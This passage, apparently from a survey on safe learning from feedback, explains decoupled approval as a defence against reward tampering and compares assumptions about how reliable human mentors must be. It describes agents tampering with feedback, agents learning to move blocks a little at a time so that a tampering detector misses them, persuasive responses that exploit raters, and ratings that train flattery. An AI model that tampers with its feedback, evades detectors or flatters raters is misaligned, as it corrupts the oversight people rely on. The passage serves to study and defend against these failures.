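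No method can learn safely in the model if every situation is very unfamiliar. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. This may be reasonable for a robot that can stand still, but a chatbot can do harm by refusing to answer someone in a medical emergency.

### Asking about a different action

An action can also interfere with the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that changes its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In ordinary training, the assistant receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so if that action inflates the score, training reinforces it.

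With decoupled approval, the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor judges how good that second action would be, including its long-term effects, and only this judgement changes the policy.

Suppose an assistant helps the user half the time and tampers with the feedback the other half. Helping deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever score the system records.

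| Action being judged | Deserved score | Recorded score, ordinary training | Average recorded score, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, only tampering gets the extra 10 points. With decoupled approval, helping and tampering each gain 5 points on average, because the assistant tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging. Helping still scores 1 point higher, so training favours it. Uesato and colleagues prove that such additions cancel out of the average policy update, as long as the amount added doesn't depend on which action is being judged.

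They tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented each feedback score, so an agent could raise its score by pushing the blocks. A network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
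| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. The supervisor had already considered long-term effects, so the agents maximised immediate approval and had no reason to plan future tampering. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as agents with secure rewards. Each method's results are averaged over only two runs.

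The additions cancel because the two actions are independent, so the agent could also use a more cautious policy to choose the action it carries out. Developers could then ask about unusual actions while users received familiar ones, even in a system that learns during use. But the supervisor has to judge an action whose effects nobody will see, as with the hypothetical queries in the previous section.

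Decoupling doesn't help against an action that raises only its own score, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing". A persuasive bad response may be self-aggrandizing, because it can win over whoever judges it even if no user receives it. Decoupled approval therefore protects the feedback from the effects of other actions, but it doesn't stop a response from exploiting the rater who judges it.

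### How reliable must the human be?

The guarantees rely on people in different ways.

| Approach | Source of information | Main assumption about it |
|---|---|---|
| Bura and colleagues | Observed rewards and safety costs | Costs are correct on average, and the starting policy is safe |
| Cohen and Hutter | A mentor's actions and observed rewards | The mentor would not cause the catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor's actions | The mentor is almost always safe, and similar situations call for similar actions |
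| Liaw and Plaut | Observed rewards | Harm is visible after acting, and doing nothing is safe |
| Uesato and colleagues | A supervisor's approval | Approval is accurate, and tampering affects all judgements equally |

A mentor who demonstrates an action doesn't have to spot the flaws in a persuasive response. Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions they would never take. In a customer service system, for example, an employee could answer a question unfamiliar to the chatbot instead of rating its draft. This protects against responses that exploit raters' mistakes, but it takes more work and requires an employee who knows the answer.

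Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so the strength of its guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better than its mentor because it also learns from rewards. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more often. But if the rewards were user ratings, the agent could also learn to flatter users more than the mentor does.

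Learning from an unreliable expert can be worse than having no expert data. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations in which a learner trusted such an expert. An expert that chose at random gave the learner no advantage. An adversarial expert made the learner believe it was in a different world, and its regret rose above that of a learner with no expert data. Raters who are all misled in the same way resemble the adversarial expert more than the random one, even if they are honest.

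A system can also learn to correct the answers people give it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that decides which experts' answers are worth paying for while learning how to adjust them. Its guarantee counts the losses from both choosing experts and adjusting their answers. It assumes that one fixed rule describes the best adjustment for each expert in every context, so an expert's errors must follow a stable pattern. Learning that pattern requires evidence of the right answer other than the expert's opinion. In the booking example, the airline's records would provide such evidence, but a thumbs-up from a user who thinks the booking succeeded would not.
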